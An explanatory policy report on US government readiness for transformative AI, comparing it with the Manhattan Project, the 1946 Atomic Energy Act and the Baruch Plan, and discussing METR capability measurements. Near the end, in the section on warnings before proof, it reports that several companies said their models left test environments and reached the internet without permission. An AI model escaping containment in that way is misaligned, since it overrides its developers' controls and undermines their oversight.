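# Is the US government prepared for transformative AI? The comparison with the Manhattan Project and nuclear weapons

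## What transformative AI is, and what it would mean for a government to be prepared

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes economies and the balance of power between states about as much as the industrial revolution did. Two claims about it recur in American politics. One is that the arrival of advanced AI is comparable to that of the atomic bomb. The other is that the US government cannot yet respond to such an event because it lacks the staff, legal authority and plans.

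Whether AI resembles nuclear weapons and whether the government is prepared for it are separate questions. AI could resemble the bomb and meet a government that had prepared well. It could also bear little resemblance to the bomb, spread through the economy as electricity did, and still catch officials without the people or powers to deal with, say, software that breaks into hospitals on its own. The evidence for each question also differs. Whether the comparison holds depends on how much harm the technology can do, how scarce its ingredients are, how long a lead lasts, and who owns it. Readiness depends on who works in the government, what the law lets them order, and how fast they have moved when something went wrong.

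The Manhattan Project was the wartime government program that built the atomic bomb. The officials in charge knew what it was making because they had ordered and paid for the work. Private companies build advanced AI, so anyone who ignores this difference when comparing the two will assume the government has knowledge that it may not have.

### The basic terms

Here, artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches skilled humans at nearly all intellectual work. Other definitions differ. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes AGI as the level at which automated systems outperform humans on most tasks, which requires better work on a narrower range of tasks. So an announcement that AGI has arrived means little unless the speaker defines the term. AGI also differs from transformative AI, which is defined by its effects rather than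 its abilities. A system with poor judgment could fall short of AGI and still transform warfare.

Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. In official Washington, the term has also meant AI in general since the autumn of 2026, because President Donald Trump has tried to rebrand AI as "super intelligence", as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) explains. The federal "Super Intelligence Force" is therefore a task force on AI of every kind. When Trump announced it, he wrote that many people consider AI "bigger than the Industrial Revolution, and the Internet", which is close to the definition of transformative AI.

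### How companies build a frontier model, and who pays

A frontier developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains the most capable AI models. The developer or a partner installs tens of thousands or more specialized chips in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. A program running on these chips has the model guess the next word throughout enormous quantities of text, and slightly adjusts the numbers inside the model after each wrong guess. In a later stage, called reinforcement learning, the program gives the model problems and strengthens whatever led to a right answer. This works best in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the result. The final numbers are the model weights, and anyone who copies them has the model without repeating the training. The developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, then test the model for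 dangerous abilities, and the company decides whether to release it. In the meantime, the company can already use the model itself. The Indian Express reports that in the autumn of 2026 Anthropic's researchers were using unreleased models whose training had ended between July and October.

Most of the money for this is private, coming from customers, investors and, lately, the stock market. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, calls Anthropic's public offering a blockbuster. Using the models is expensive too. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October 2026 at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. Federal agencies buy access to finished models, and the government controls which foreigners may buy the chips. But the companies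 choose what to train and when, and officials have to ask them what the next model can do.

### What the systems could do in late 2026

The measure that alarmed and skeptical writers both argue over comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. A model then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

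p(t) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b·log t))

Here t is the time a human expert needs, p is the chance that the model succeeds, and a and b are numbers METR fits for each model. The 50% time horizon is the t at which p equals one half, so log t = a/b. It measures the difficulty of the task, not how long a model can work alone.

During 2026 the models became too capable for this test to measure reliably. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, on May 8, it warned that its tasks gave no reliable reading above 16 hours. OpenAI's figures come from its own research work. From March to October 2026, the estimated success rate of its agents (models that carry out a task step by step without supervision) rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. On November 5 METR published a study of Anthropic which found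 that the company's models had improved about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. *AI #196*, a late November newsletter by Zvi Mowshowitz, reports second-hand that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann Hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics, and that Anthropic has since cut the computer-checkable proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000.

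The 1.9 suggests that AI has begun to speed up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. They compared scores on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, and concluded that most of the acceleration by October 2026 was due to AI, with human researchers still in control. Outsiders cannot check the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic, which had the right to redact, removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. The most striking number about individual staff, a roughly twelvefold gain in productivity, is based on interviews and informal polls in which employees rated themselves.

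There are rival explanations for Anthropic's acceleration. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, notes that much of the visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the gain, though their analysis doesn't establish how much AI contributed. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Both findings can be true if the extra money went into something else, such as staff or experiments. There is stronger evidence that progress has sped up across the industry. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds a clear acceleration on several measures, but dates it to the release of "reasoning" models in 2024 and warns that it may not extend to tasks whose answers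 are hard to check.

Naam's larger complaint is about reliability. He calculates that, at an 80% success rate, AI at Google manages research tasks of only about nine minutes and AI at OpenAI about 16 minutes, even after he allows for ambiguous assignments and faulty tools. On METR's chart, Mythos Preview manages four-hour tasks at the same success rate. Naam's OpenAI figure comes from the company's own data and is consistent with its 46%, because he requires 80% success while OpenAI reports how often its agents complete a longer task.

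Which threshold matters depends on the user. A laboratory that wants to hand over its research to a model needs a high success rate. An intruder can accept a lower one, because he can choose among targets and easily try again. Retrying doesn't always help, however. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, METR found that an agent running GPT-5, an OpenAI model of 2025, always succeeded at about a third and always failed at another third. Still, a model may become a security problem well before it is reliable enough to do an employee's work.

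METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks to its test, in an update published on November 20 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's summary, progress is still exponential on work a computer can check, but weaker on work that needs judgment. When asked to design new AI evaluations, the models produced none that METR's researchers considered useful. The older trend also has a statistical problem. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. A model could therefore go from three minutes to 30 far more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold jumps. Some early progress was thus easier than the trend implied, which skews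 forecasts that rely on those years. For tasks longer than half an hour, the relation between length and difficulty is close to the one METR assumed.

None of this is yet transformative AI, and OpenAI reports that humans remain central to its research. Estimates of how long the government has to prepare differ. Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, sees "a reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster will kill very large numbers of people or someone will overthrow the government. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) treats that timeline as an outlier and puts the consensus, even among people who fear such outcomes, at a few years. That is still a short time for a government to hire specialists and pass laws.

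### Five abilities that make up readiness

In this report, a government is prepared for transformative AI if it has five abilities. The list is the report's own and has no official standing. Each ability comes with a question that a prepared government could answer.

- To know what developers' systems can do. Who in government can test a model before release, or before its maker puts it to work in-house?
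- To judge what the findings mean. When a company's evidence allows two readings, which federal office employs people who can say which is better?
- To decide. Which official settles whether a dangerous model may go on sale, and within how many days?
- To act. If the president wants a model withdrawn, what law obliges the company to comply, and who checks that it has?
- To withstand an attack or an accident. If AI agents disable a power company's control systems, how soon do the lights come back on?

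METR's work shows roughly how demanding the first two are. One evaluation on its standard tasks takes about 1,000 runs and typically at least one to two weeks. METR has too few people to cover every release, and its public page lists GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7 among recent models without a measurement. Its access also depends on company policy, as Mother Jones points out, though Anthropic has said it will give six METR staff "employee-like" access. Officials who rely on published tests of this kind learn only what the company allows the tester to publish.

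Knowing, judging, deciding and acting depend on one another, since an order based on a misread test can do more harm than no order. The ability to withstand an attack depends less on the other four. A hospital that can run on paper records for a week protects its patients during a cyberattack even if the government did not foresee it. This standard of preparedness does not measure whether a government acts wisely. A government that could seize a developer's data centers overnight would score well on acting even if the seizure was a bad idea.

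### The federal bodies involved

No single department covers all five abilities. These are the main bodies:

- The White House. The president takes the largest decisions, and the National Security Council, his forum for foreign and military policy, brings the departments' positions together beforehand.
- The Commerce Department. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which bore the name US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests frontier models. Its Bureau of Industry and Security runs export controls, the rules that forbid or license the supply of a technology to foreigners. The government has applied them to chips and, in 2026, to AI models.
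- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. It buys AI for the armed forces and can write conditions into its contracts.
- The National Security Agency (NSA), a part of the Pentagon. It intercepts foreign communications and helps to protect military and intelligence networks.
- The Department of Energy. Its national laboratories have supercomputers, nuclear weapons designers and staff with clearance for secret work.
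- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security. It helps civilian agencies and the owners of power grids, hospitals and water systems to defend their networks, mostly by advice.
- The Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the intelligence agencies.
- Congress, which passes laws, grants money and can summon officials and executives. Democrats won both chambers in the elections of November 2026, and Novak, in *DOJ Launches ‘Super Intelligence’ Task Force Because Apparently We’re Still Doing This*, thinks investigations very likely once the new members take their seats in January.

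On October 4, 2026, Trump put the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton, in charge of the Super Intelligence Force, which is to coordinate federal work on AI and reports to the president and his chief of staff. Its members include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) also lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. The Justice Department announced its own task force on November 5. The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* describes its job as coordinating the department's criminal and civil cases that involve AI, recommending enforcement priorities and serving as the main point of contact with Clayton's group. If the task force asks,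 prosecutors are to notify it before they open an AI investigation or seek charges.

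## 1933 to 1949: how the United States built the atomic bomb and tried to control it

When physicists first warned Washington about an atomic bomb in 1939, the federal government had no office or budget for the subject and hardly anyone who could judge whether the warning was sound. By 1945 it owned an industry comparable in size to the American car industry. The government built this industry very quickly, but it had taken longer to decide to start.

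### From warning to decision

In September 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled Nazi Germany for London, thought of a way to release the energy stored in atoms. If the nucleus (core) of an atom absorbed one neutron, an uncharged particle, and gave off two, those two could strike other nuclei, and the reaction would spread by itself. Szilard didn't know of an element that behaved this way. That year Ernest Rutherford, a leading nuclear physicist, dismissed public hopes of atomic power as "moonshine".

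The element turned out to be uranium. In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, found that a uranium nucleus breaks in two when a neutron hits it. Physicists soon established that this splitting, or fission, also releases neutrons. A chain reaction depends on k, the average number of neutrons from each fission that cause another fission. If k is below 1, the reaction dies out. If k is exactly 1, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor. If k is 2, the number of fissions doubles at each step, and after 80 doublings the total is 2^81 − 1, or about 2.4 × 10^24, roughly the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. A small lump loses too many neutrons through its surface, so a bomb needs a minimum amount, called the critical mass, whose size nobody knew in 1939.

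Scientists who took the news to the Army and Navy got no money, according to the Department of Energy's *Committee on Uranium*. Most American physicists were also slow to act. The government's official 1945 account, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, explains that those born in the country were so unused to military work that they hardly realized what needed doing. The warnings came mainly from a small group of immigrants around Szilard, who helped Albert Einstein write to President Franklin Roosevelt on August 2, 1939. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of the president, presented the letter on October 11, and Roosevelt set up a Uranium Committee that met ten days later. The committee's first outlay was $6,000 in February 1940, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling, 2010), a Department of Energy history.

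For most of the next two years the government paid only for modest university research, partly because it was unclear whether a bomb was possible. By March 1940 physicists had shown that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, a variety (isotope) that makes up about one part in 140 of natural uranium. A bomb needs fast neutrons, because a slower reaction blows the metal apart before much energy comes out, and nobody had enough separated uranium-235 to test whether fast ones would work. Officials who wanted to wait could cite Enrico Fermi, who led the chain-reaction experiments at Columbia University. He was confident of building a reactor but in 1939 saw "little likelihood of an atomic bomb".

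The rest of the delay was administrative. In June 1940 Vannevar Bush, a science administrator, persuaded Roosevelt in under ten minutes to create a committee for military research, which took over the uranium work. Bush blocked further publication on uranium and barred foreign-born scientists from membership, although such scientists had raised the alarm. He then asked the National Academy of Sciences for advice. Its first panel reported in May 1941 that a bomb might come at an unknown date, but certainly not before 1945. A second panel reported in July that it could not promise any immediate applications.

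Days later Bush received a draft report from a British group codenamed the MAUD Committee. It estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, that existing aircraft could carry the bomb, and that it could be ready in about two years. The Nuclear Museum dates serious American commitment to this report, and Gosling also treats it as the turning point. Its forecast was worse than the American one. The bomb took four years, and two methods that the British dismissed, plutonium production and electromagnetic separation, both worked. But the MAUD report told officials what to build and how much material it would take, which the Academy's panels had not.

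Bush briefed Roosevelt on October 9, 1941. The president told him to find out whether a bomb was possible and what it would cost, and to come back before starting production. In November, a third Academy panel confirmed the main British conclusions but gave a much wider range for the critical mass than the British had, from two to 100 kilograms. Roosevelt returned the report with a handwritten "OK" on January 19, 1942, six weeks after the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor. The government had therefore begun to speed up the work before the United States entered the war, but the large sums came afterwards.

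Bush's organization could run laboratories but, according to the Nuclear Museum, lacked the resources for full-scale construction. Bush therefore turned to the Army, whose Corps of Engineers set up the Manhattan Engineer District in August 1942. Its first commander delayed buying a site in Tennessee that the scientists wanted immediately. On September 17 the Army put Leslie Groves, an engineer who had worked on building the Pentagon, in charge of the project. Within two days he had moved to obtain the site and secured a higher priority for scarce materials.

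| From | To | Time | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery of fission, December 1938 | Roosevelt hears of Einstein's letter, October 11, 1939 | about 10 months | A friend with access to the president |
| First meeting of the Uranium Committee, October 21, 1939 | Bush briefs Roosevelt, October 9, 1941 | almost 24 months | The MAUD report |
| Bush's briefing | Groves's appointment, September 17, 1942 | 11 months | Entry into the war and the need for a builder |
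| Groves's appointment | First test, July 16, 1945 | 34 months | Enough plutonium and a design that could use it |
| First test | Hiroshima, August 6, 1945 | 3 weeks | |

The government thus took about 45 months after the discovery of fission to appoint a man who could build the bomb, and he took another 34 months to test one. University laboratories made progress during those first 45 months, discovering plutonium and working out several production methods. But in 1939 the government lacked the ability to judge, the second of the five abilities listed above. Szilard and Einstein had warned the president of the danger, but he had nobody in office who could assess it.

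### Two materials, made in parallel

Making the explosive material took more effort than designing the bomb. Uranium-235 and the common uranium-238 are chemically identical, so engineers had to separate them using the small difference in their weight. In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a stream of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply into a separate collector. A single laboratory instrument of 1940 would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram this way. In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas flows through a barrier with millions of microscopic holes per square inch. The lighter molecules pass through slightly more often, so the plant repeats the step many times.

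Plutonium avoided this problem. In a reactor, uranium-238 captures a neutron and becomes plutonium-239 in two steps. Plutonium-239 also undergoes fission, and because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it. But in early 1942 nobody had built a reactor or isolated enough plutonium to weigh.

In May 1942 the scientists in charge could not tell which of four methods would work best, so they recommended pursuing all of them. In November the project's leaders dropped one, the centrifuge, after vibration kept breaking its parts. They decided to build full-size plants for the other three without trying small ones first. On December 1 Groves told the chemical company DuPont to start designing and building the plutonium works. The next day, Fermi's team in Chicago achieved the first self-sustaining chain reaction. Their reactor, a stack of 400 tons of graphite and 56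 tons of uranium and uranium oxide, produced half a watt.

The project split the work among three sites. Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, enriched uranium (raised its share of uranium-235). Hanford, in Washington State, made plutonium. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs under the physicist Robert Oppenheimer.

The duplication was expensive and proved necessary. The first electromagnetic unit at Oak Ridge leaked and short-circuited so badly that Groves shut it down in December 1943. The gaseous diffusion plant had no usable barrier. In April 1944 Oppenheimer told Groves about another process, thermal diffusion, which separates the isotopes between a hot and a cold pipe. The Navy had been developing it separately because Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb project, and Groves did not know how far it had progressed. He gave a contractor 90 days to get a plant running. The project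 eventually ran the processes in sequence, with the diffusion plants supplying slightly enriched uranium and the electromagnetic units bringing it to weapons grade. Groves's review committee had ranked gaseous diffusion first in 1942, but if he had relied on it alone, he would probably have had no uranium bomb by August 1945.

Scientists at Los Alamos had planned a plutonium bomb in which a gun would fire one piece of plutonium into another. In 1944 they found that plutonium from a reactor contained a second isotope, plutonium-240, whose stray neutrons would set off the reaction too early and melt the pieces before they met. The laboratory gave up the plutonium gun in July and turned to implosion, in which explosives around a ball of plutonium squeeze it until a chain reaction starts. The designers were unsure that this would work, so they tested it in the New Mexico desert on July 16, 1945.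 The explosion, known as Trinity, was equal to about 18,600 tons of TNT.

The bomb's designers were confident enough in the uranium gun design that they did not test it in a nuclear explosion before the United States dropped the bomb on Hiroshima on August 6, 1945. It initially killed 70,000 people, and the death toll reached 140,000 by the end of the year. Three days after Hiroshima, a plutonium bomb initially killed 40,000 people in Nagasaki, where the toll reached 70,000 by January. Japan surrendered on August 14.

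### Contractors, cost and secrecy

The government paid for the plants, and private companies built and ran most of them. Stone & Webster built the electromagnetic plant and Tennessee Eastman operated it. DuPont, still sensitive to charges that it had profiteered in the First World War, took the plutonium work for its costs plus one dollar. It also offered its patents to the government and promised to leave the bomb business after the war.

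The companies contributed engineering judgment as well as labor. DuPont's engineers put extra fuel tubes into the first Hanford reactor, though some scientists complained that this was too cautious. In September 1944, within two days of starting, the reactor gradually lost power and stopped because xenon, a by-product of fission, was absorbing its neutrons. Putting fuel in the extra tubes let the operators raise the power enough to overcome the effect. The Army lacked this expertise and bought it from the companies. It also had to compromise with the scientists. Groves first planned Los Alamos as a military laboratory staffed by commissioned officers, but leading recruits objected, and it stayed civilian.

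The project cost about $2.2 billion from 1942 to 1946, or $22 billion in 2008 dollars, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009). An early estimate for 1942 to 1944 was about $148 million, one-fifteenth of the final cost. In its peak year the project cost 0.4% of gross domestic product and 1% of federal spending. The Congressional Research Service dates that peak to 1946, which looks like a mistake. Gosling puts spending at $100 million a month by mid-1944, and the two percentages are consistent only if federal spending was about 40% of the economy, a wartime level. At its peak the project employed about 130,000 people.

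Many of the workers didn't know what they were making until they heard about Hiroshima on the radio. Groves divided the work so that people knew little beyond their own tasks. In Oak Ridge, a closed town of 75,000 at its height, even children wore identification badges. Los Alamos was a partial exception. Oppenheimer had argued that its scientists would work faster and make fewer errors if they could talk freely to each other inside the fence, and Groves agreed.

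Secrecy also excluded the people who would normally have supervised such spending. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions or visiting the sites. In February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department what the Congressional Research Service calls a "blank check", though they knew almost nothing about the project. Vice President Harry Truman did not get a full briefing until April 25, 1945, 13 days after Roosevelt's death made him president.

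Gosling calls the secrecy a blessing in disguise, because Groves could make decisions with little regard for ordinary politics. This is a fair judgment about the speed of the decisions but a less convincing one about their quality, since very few people were in a position to object. In June 1945 the Franck Report, written by a group of Chicago scientists, urged the government to demonstrate the bomb in an uninhabited area first and warned of an arms race if it did not. The Interim Committee, a small advisory body, rejected the proposal on June 21.

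### The German program and the Soviet agents

Fear of a German bomb had driven the project from the start. Scientists believed Germany had a two-year lead and might have a usable weapon by 1942 or 1943. But the German program never got beyond the laboratory, and it had foundered by mid-1942, before the Army appointed Groves. The United States had little reliable intelligence about the program until late in the war, when the ALSOS mission, a team sent to Europe to investigate German research, established how little progress it had made. Before then, in August 1944, Groves and the Army chief of staff, George Marshall, had acknowledged that Germany might surrender first and that the bomb would probably be used against Japan.

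Security officers failed to keep the project secret from the Soviet Union. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed nuclear secrets to Moscow from 1942 to 1949. Other agents also reported to Moscow. When Truman told Joseph Stalin at the Potsdam conference in July 1945 that the United States had a powerful new weapon, Stalin casually replied that he hoped it would be put to good use against Japan. Soviet intelligence had been receiving information about the project since the summer of 1942, almost three years before Truman was briefed on it.

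It is hard to tell how much the spies shortened the American monopoly, because well-informed Americans never expected it to last. In September 1944 Bush and James Conant, the Harvard president who worked under him, estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. After hearing from the project's industrial contractors in June 1945, the Interim Committee put the lead over the Soviet Union at three to ten years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, just over four years after Trinity.

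### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

The Interim Committee drafted a bill on atomic energy in July 1945, before the public knew that the bomb existed. In October Truman urged Congress to pass a version of it, the May-Johnson bill. It would have given the armed forces a strong place on the commission in charge of atomic energy and set penalties of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules. Groves, Bush and Conant testified in favor. But many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge, who had put up with military control during the war, would not accept it in peacetime and organized against the bill in Washington. Truman withdrew his support. In December Senator Brien McMahon introduced an alternative, which Truman signed as the Atomic Energy Act on August 1, 1946.

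The Act created the Atomic Energy Commission, a board of five full-time civilians, which on January 1, 1947 took over the Army's monopoly on atomic research and development. The law's most unusual provision extended the state's monopoly from plants and materials to knowledge. Data on making atomic weapons, producing fissile material (the uranium or plutonium that sustains the reaction) and using that material for power were secret from the moment they came into being, unless the Commission released them. Ordinarily, information becomes secret when an official classifies it. The rule, later called "born secret", applied even to a private person who worked something out without seeing a government file.

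### The Baruch Plan

American law could not bind the Soviet Union, and some of the bomb's makers had been looking for an international solution since 1944. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr asked Roosevelt and the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, to share atomic information before an arms race began, but they rejected the idea that September. In the same month, Bush and Conant proposed international agreements to prevent secret research and surprise attacks.

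Their ideas reappeared in the Acheson-Lilienthal report of March 1946, which Oppenheimer largely shaped for a State Department committee. The report proposed an international authority that would control every dangerous activity itself, and would license and inspect the rest. It included no punishment for violations. According to an article by the Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement relied on transparency and cooperation, so the plan depended on the United States and the Soviet Union working together.

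Bernard Baruch, an adviser to presidents since the First World War, presented the American proposal to a United Nations commission on June 14, 1946. "We are here to make a choice between the quick and the dead," he began (quoted in Williams 2005). Baruch kept the international authority but also demanded fixed penalties for offenses such as owning a bomb illegally, and that no country be able to use its UN veto to escape them.

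The Soviet Union replied a few days later with a plan named after its delegate, Andrei Gromyko. The two sides disagreed about the veto and the order of events. Baruch wanted international control first, after which the United States would give up its bombs in stages, each one after another part of the control system was in place. The Soviets wanted to abolish the bombs first, and argued that they couldn't negotiate fairly with a state that might use its monopoly to coerce others. American officials saw Soviet troops threatening eastern Europe while their own forces were going home, and refused to surrender the weapon before they had controls they could trust. Either order required one side to take the larger risk that the other would not keep its word. Neither side changed its position in six months of talks. The Soviet Union abstained when the commission voted on December 31, and Baruch's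 plan had failed by early 1947.

Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, think the plan would have failed even without Baruch's additions. They call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more causes than were necessary to produce it. American and Soviet expectations were far apart, their interests collided around the world, and mistrust had been growing since early 1945. By the middle of 1946, about when Baruch spoke, the US administration had given up whatever hope it had in international control. Zaidi and Dafoe admit that this is a single case and that historians know much less about the Soviet side. Still, their explanation is more convincing than one based on the veto, because the two countries would have disagreed over who should move first even without the veto dispute.

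They also draw a more hopeful lesson. A scheme that would normally have sounded naive became the official policy of the only state with the bomb, and even some hard-headed believers in national power supported it. It is less clear how sincere that support was. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan*, a later study for Congress, calls the plan an early and serious attempt at control. That seems right about the people who drafted the first version, but doubtful about the administration that negotiated in the second half of 1946.

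### Why the state could keep control

The US government was the only customer for the bomb. The Congressional Research Service considers this a critical difference between the Manhattan Project and federal energy research, where private firms must want the product. No company had an atomic business to lose when the government took charge, and DuPont had promised in advance to leave the field.

The material was scarce too. The United States had a stock of 1,200 tons of high-grade ore on Staten Island and arranged for more from Canada and the Colorado Plateau, the only domestic source. Turning ore into a bomb took enormous plants. The main building for gaseous diffusion covered nearly 43 acres, and Hanford occupied almost half a million acres. Because ore and plants were the bottleneck, the government could accept the risk of publishing the Smyth Report, a general account of the science, six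 days after Hiroshima. The Acheson-Lilienthal report relied on the same bottleneck, because inspectors could keep track of ore and plants.

The war also let the Army remove about 3,000 people from the Oak Ridge site within weeks, spend without debate and impose secrecy on scientists who disliked it. Much of the tolerance for such measures disappeared within months of Japan's surrender, as the defeat of the May-Johnson bill showed. But the single buyer, the scarce material and the giant plants were still there in 1946, and Congress could use them to build a peacetime monopoly without keeping the Army in charge.

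## How AI came to be compared with nuclear weapons, and where the comparison holds

Researchers have compared advanced AI with atomic energy for more than a decade. They first used the comparison to ask how to limit a dangerous invention, and officials later used it to call for a race. But unlike atomic energy in 1946, advanced AI is built by private companies and has millions of customers.

### From specialist papers to official slogans

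In 2015 Katja Grace studied Szilard's attempts to keep fission research secret before the war and found that he had limited or ambiguous success at best. In 2019 the legal scholar Matthijs Maas looked to nuclear arms control for ways to limit military AI. Because compliance with a treaty on software is hard to verify, he and others emphasized measures that can help when inspection falls short, such as shared norms and communities of experts. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews both studies.

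*Roadmap to a Roadmap* (Levin and Maas, 2020) asks how anyone could tell that AGI was close enough for a huge government project to finish building it. Its answer depends on "surface area", meaning how easily a problem divides into parts that many people can work on at once. The atomic bomb had very little surface area in 1932. If the United States had spent 40% of its GDP on military uses of nuclear physics that year, it would probably still have had no bomb by 1935, because nobody knew which tasks to give the engineers. By 1942 scientists had a list of tasks, such as separating isotopes and shaping explosives, and more money could speed up all of them.

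Levin and Maas call this stage a runway. The Manhattan Project and the Apollo moon program each cost about 0.4% of GDP in their peak years, which in 2020 would have been about $80 billion. Building the Large Hadron Collider, the giant particle accelerator near Geneva, cost about $475 million a year. They considered three possibilities: AI research would reach a runway later, it was already on one, or a single cheap discovery would bring AGI so suddenly that there would be no runway. They thought the first was most likely, partly because no AI laboratory had secured funding of even a few billion dollars a year.

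That evidence is out of date. In *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, Chessen and Martell (2025) warned that training one model might cost $100 billion by 2027, as much as they estimated a Manhattan-sized program would cost in a year. If they are right, companies can pay for an effort that Levin and Maas thought only a few rich states could afford. A government that wanted to repeat the Manhattan Project would then have to contribute something other than money.

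The 2020 paper also warns diplomats that governments find it easy to support cooperation on AI while AGI looks distant. That support could disappear very quickly once one government believes that a large enough budget would let it reach AGI first.

The comparison spread to the public after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022. In 2023 leading AI scientists signed a statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be "a global priority alongside other societal-scale ...". AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* describes how Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and his colleagues argued for an international regulator on the scale of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, recommends a history of the atomic bomb to his employees and has compared himself to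 Szilard.

Officials then used the comparison to encourage competition, whereas Maas had studied nuclear history to find ways of restraining it. In November 2024, a congressional commission on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. In February 2025, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". The Energy Department posted that "AI is the next Manhattan Project, and THE UNITED STATES WILL WIN", according to Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*.

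### What scholars use the comparison for

Hatz, who studies peace and conflict at Uppsala University, searched academic databases and the web for English-language works that use nuclear history to give advice about AI. She selected 43 and sorted them by the problem they address: the first years of a new technology, strategy between rival powers, international institutions and treaties, or safety rules within a country.

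Hatz's central finding is that several uses of the comparison don't require AI and nuclear weapons to be alike, so critics' usual objection that the two are too different to compare doesn't apply to them. Nuclear strategy provides a vocabulary for deterrence and stability, which helps writers state exactly where AI differs. Past failures serve as warnings. The fate of the Baruch Plan, for example, suggests that a rival will reject a scheme that preserves one country's lead. Precedents also make radical ideas easier to discuss. International control of chips sounds less eccentric because the United States once proposed international ownership of dangerous atomic activities.

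Hatz's review included only works that engaged with a nuclear case or theory and made recommendations about AI, so it mostly covers writers who had already found the comparison useful. It shows how they use the comparison, but it can't show that anyone made better policy as a result. Her finding also gives little support to the official slogans, because calling AI the next Manhattan Project implies that what worked in 1942 will work again, and that does depend on the two cases being similar.

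### Warnings before proof

With both nuclear weapons and AI, people at the forefront of the work were among the first to raise the alarm, as a Common Dreams commentary points out. Szilard worried about a chain reaction before he knew of an element that could sustain one, and AI scientists signed the 2023 statement before any AI system had caused mass deaths. The Federation of American Scientists, which builders of the first bombs founded in November 1945, has also written about AI, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026).

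Manhattan Project physicists could settle their disagreements about quantities such as the critical mass by experiment, and the Trinity test showed that an implosion bomb worked. AI researchers disagree about how future systems will behave, and no single experiment would settle that. Some of the people warning about AI also sell it, so officials have reason to check both their warnings and their reassurances.

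AI has also caused no disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. A 2026 critique in *Foreign Affairs*, translated into Russian by the Azerbaijani site Minval Politika, argues that the bombings of 1945 turned fear into political action. Several companies have reported that their models left test environments and reached the internet without permission. These incidents alarmed officials in Washington, but they did no large-scale damage and remain remote from most people's lives. The critique concludes that the world must not wait for something worse before acting.

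The Interim Committee started drafting its bill on atomic energy before the bombing of Hiroshima. A government that doesn't expect decisive proof about AI could likewise set rules in advance and make them depend on test results. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) proposes that companies assess the risks of advanced systems in secure facilities before release, much as laboratories do with dangerous pathogens.

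### A decisive lead, and the race for it

Levin and Maas thought that the first state to have AGI could gain geopolitical dominance. This idea draws on nuclear weapons, whose strategic value is close to all or nothing because even a crude one changes how other states treat its owner. AI Frontiers argues that the value of AI is continuous, so a country with slightly worse models gets slightly less benefit. But an AI that improves itself might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close. METR found that AI has begun to speed up Anthropic's research. That is consistent with this possibility, but it doesn't show that the leader is pulling away, because competitors can speed up their work in the same way.

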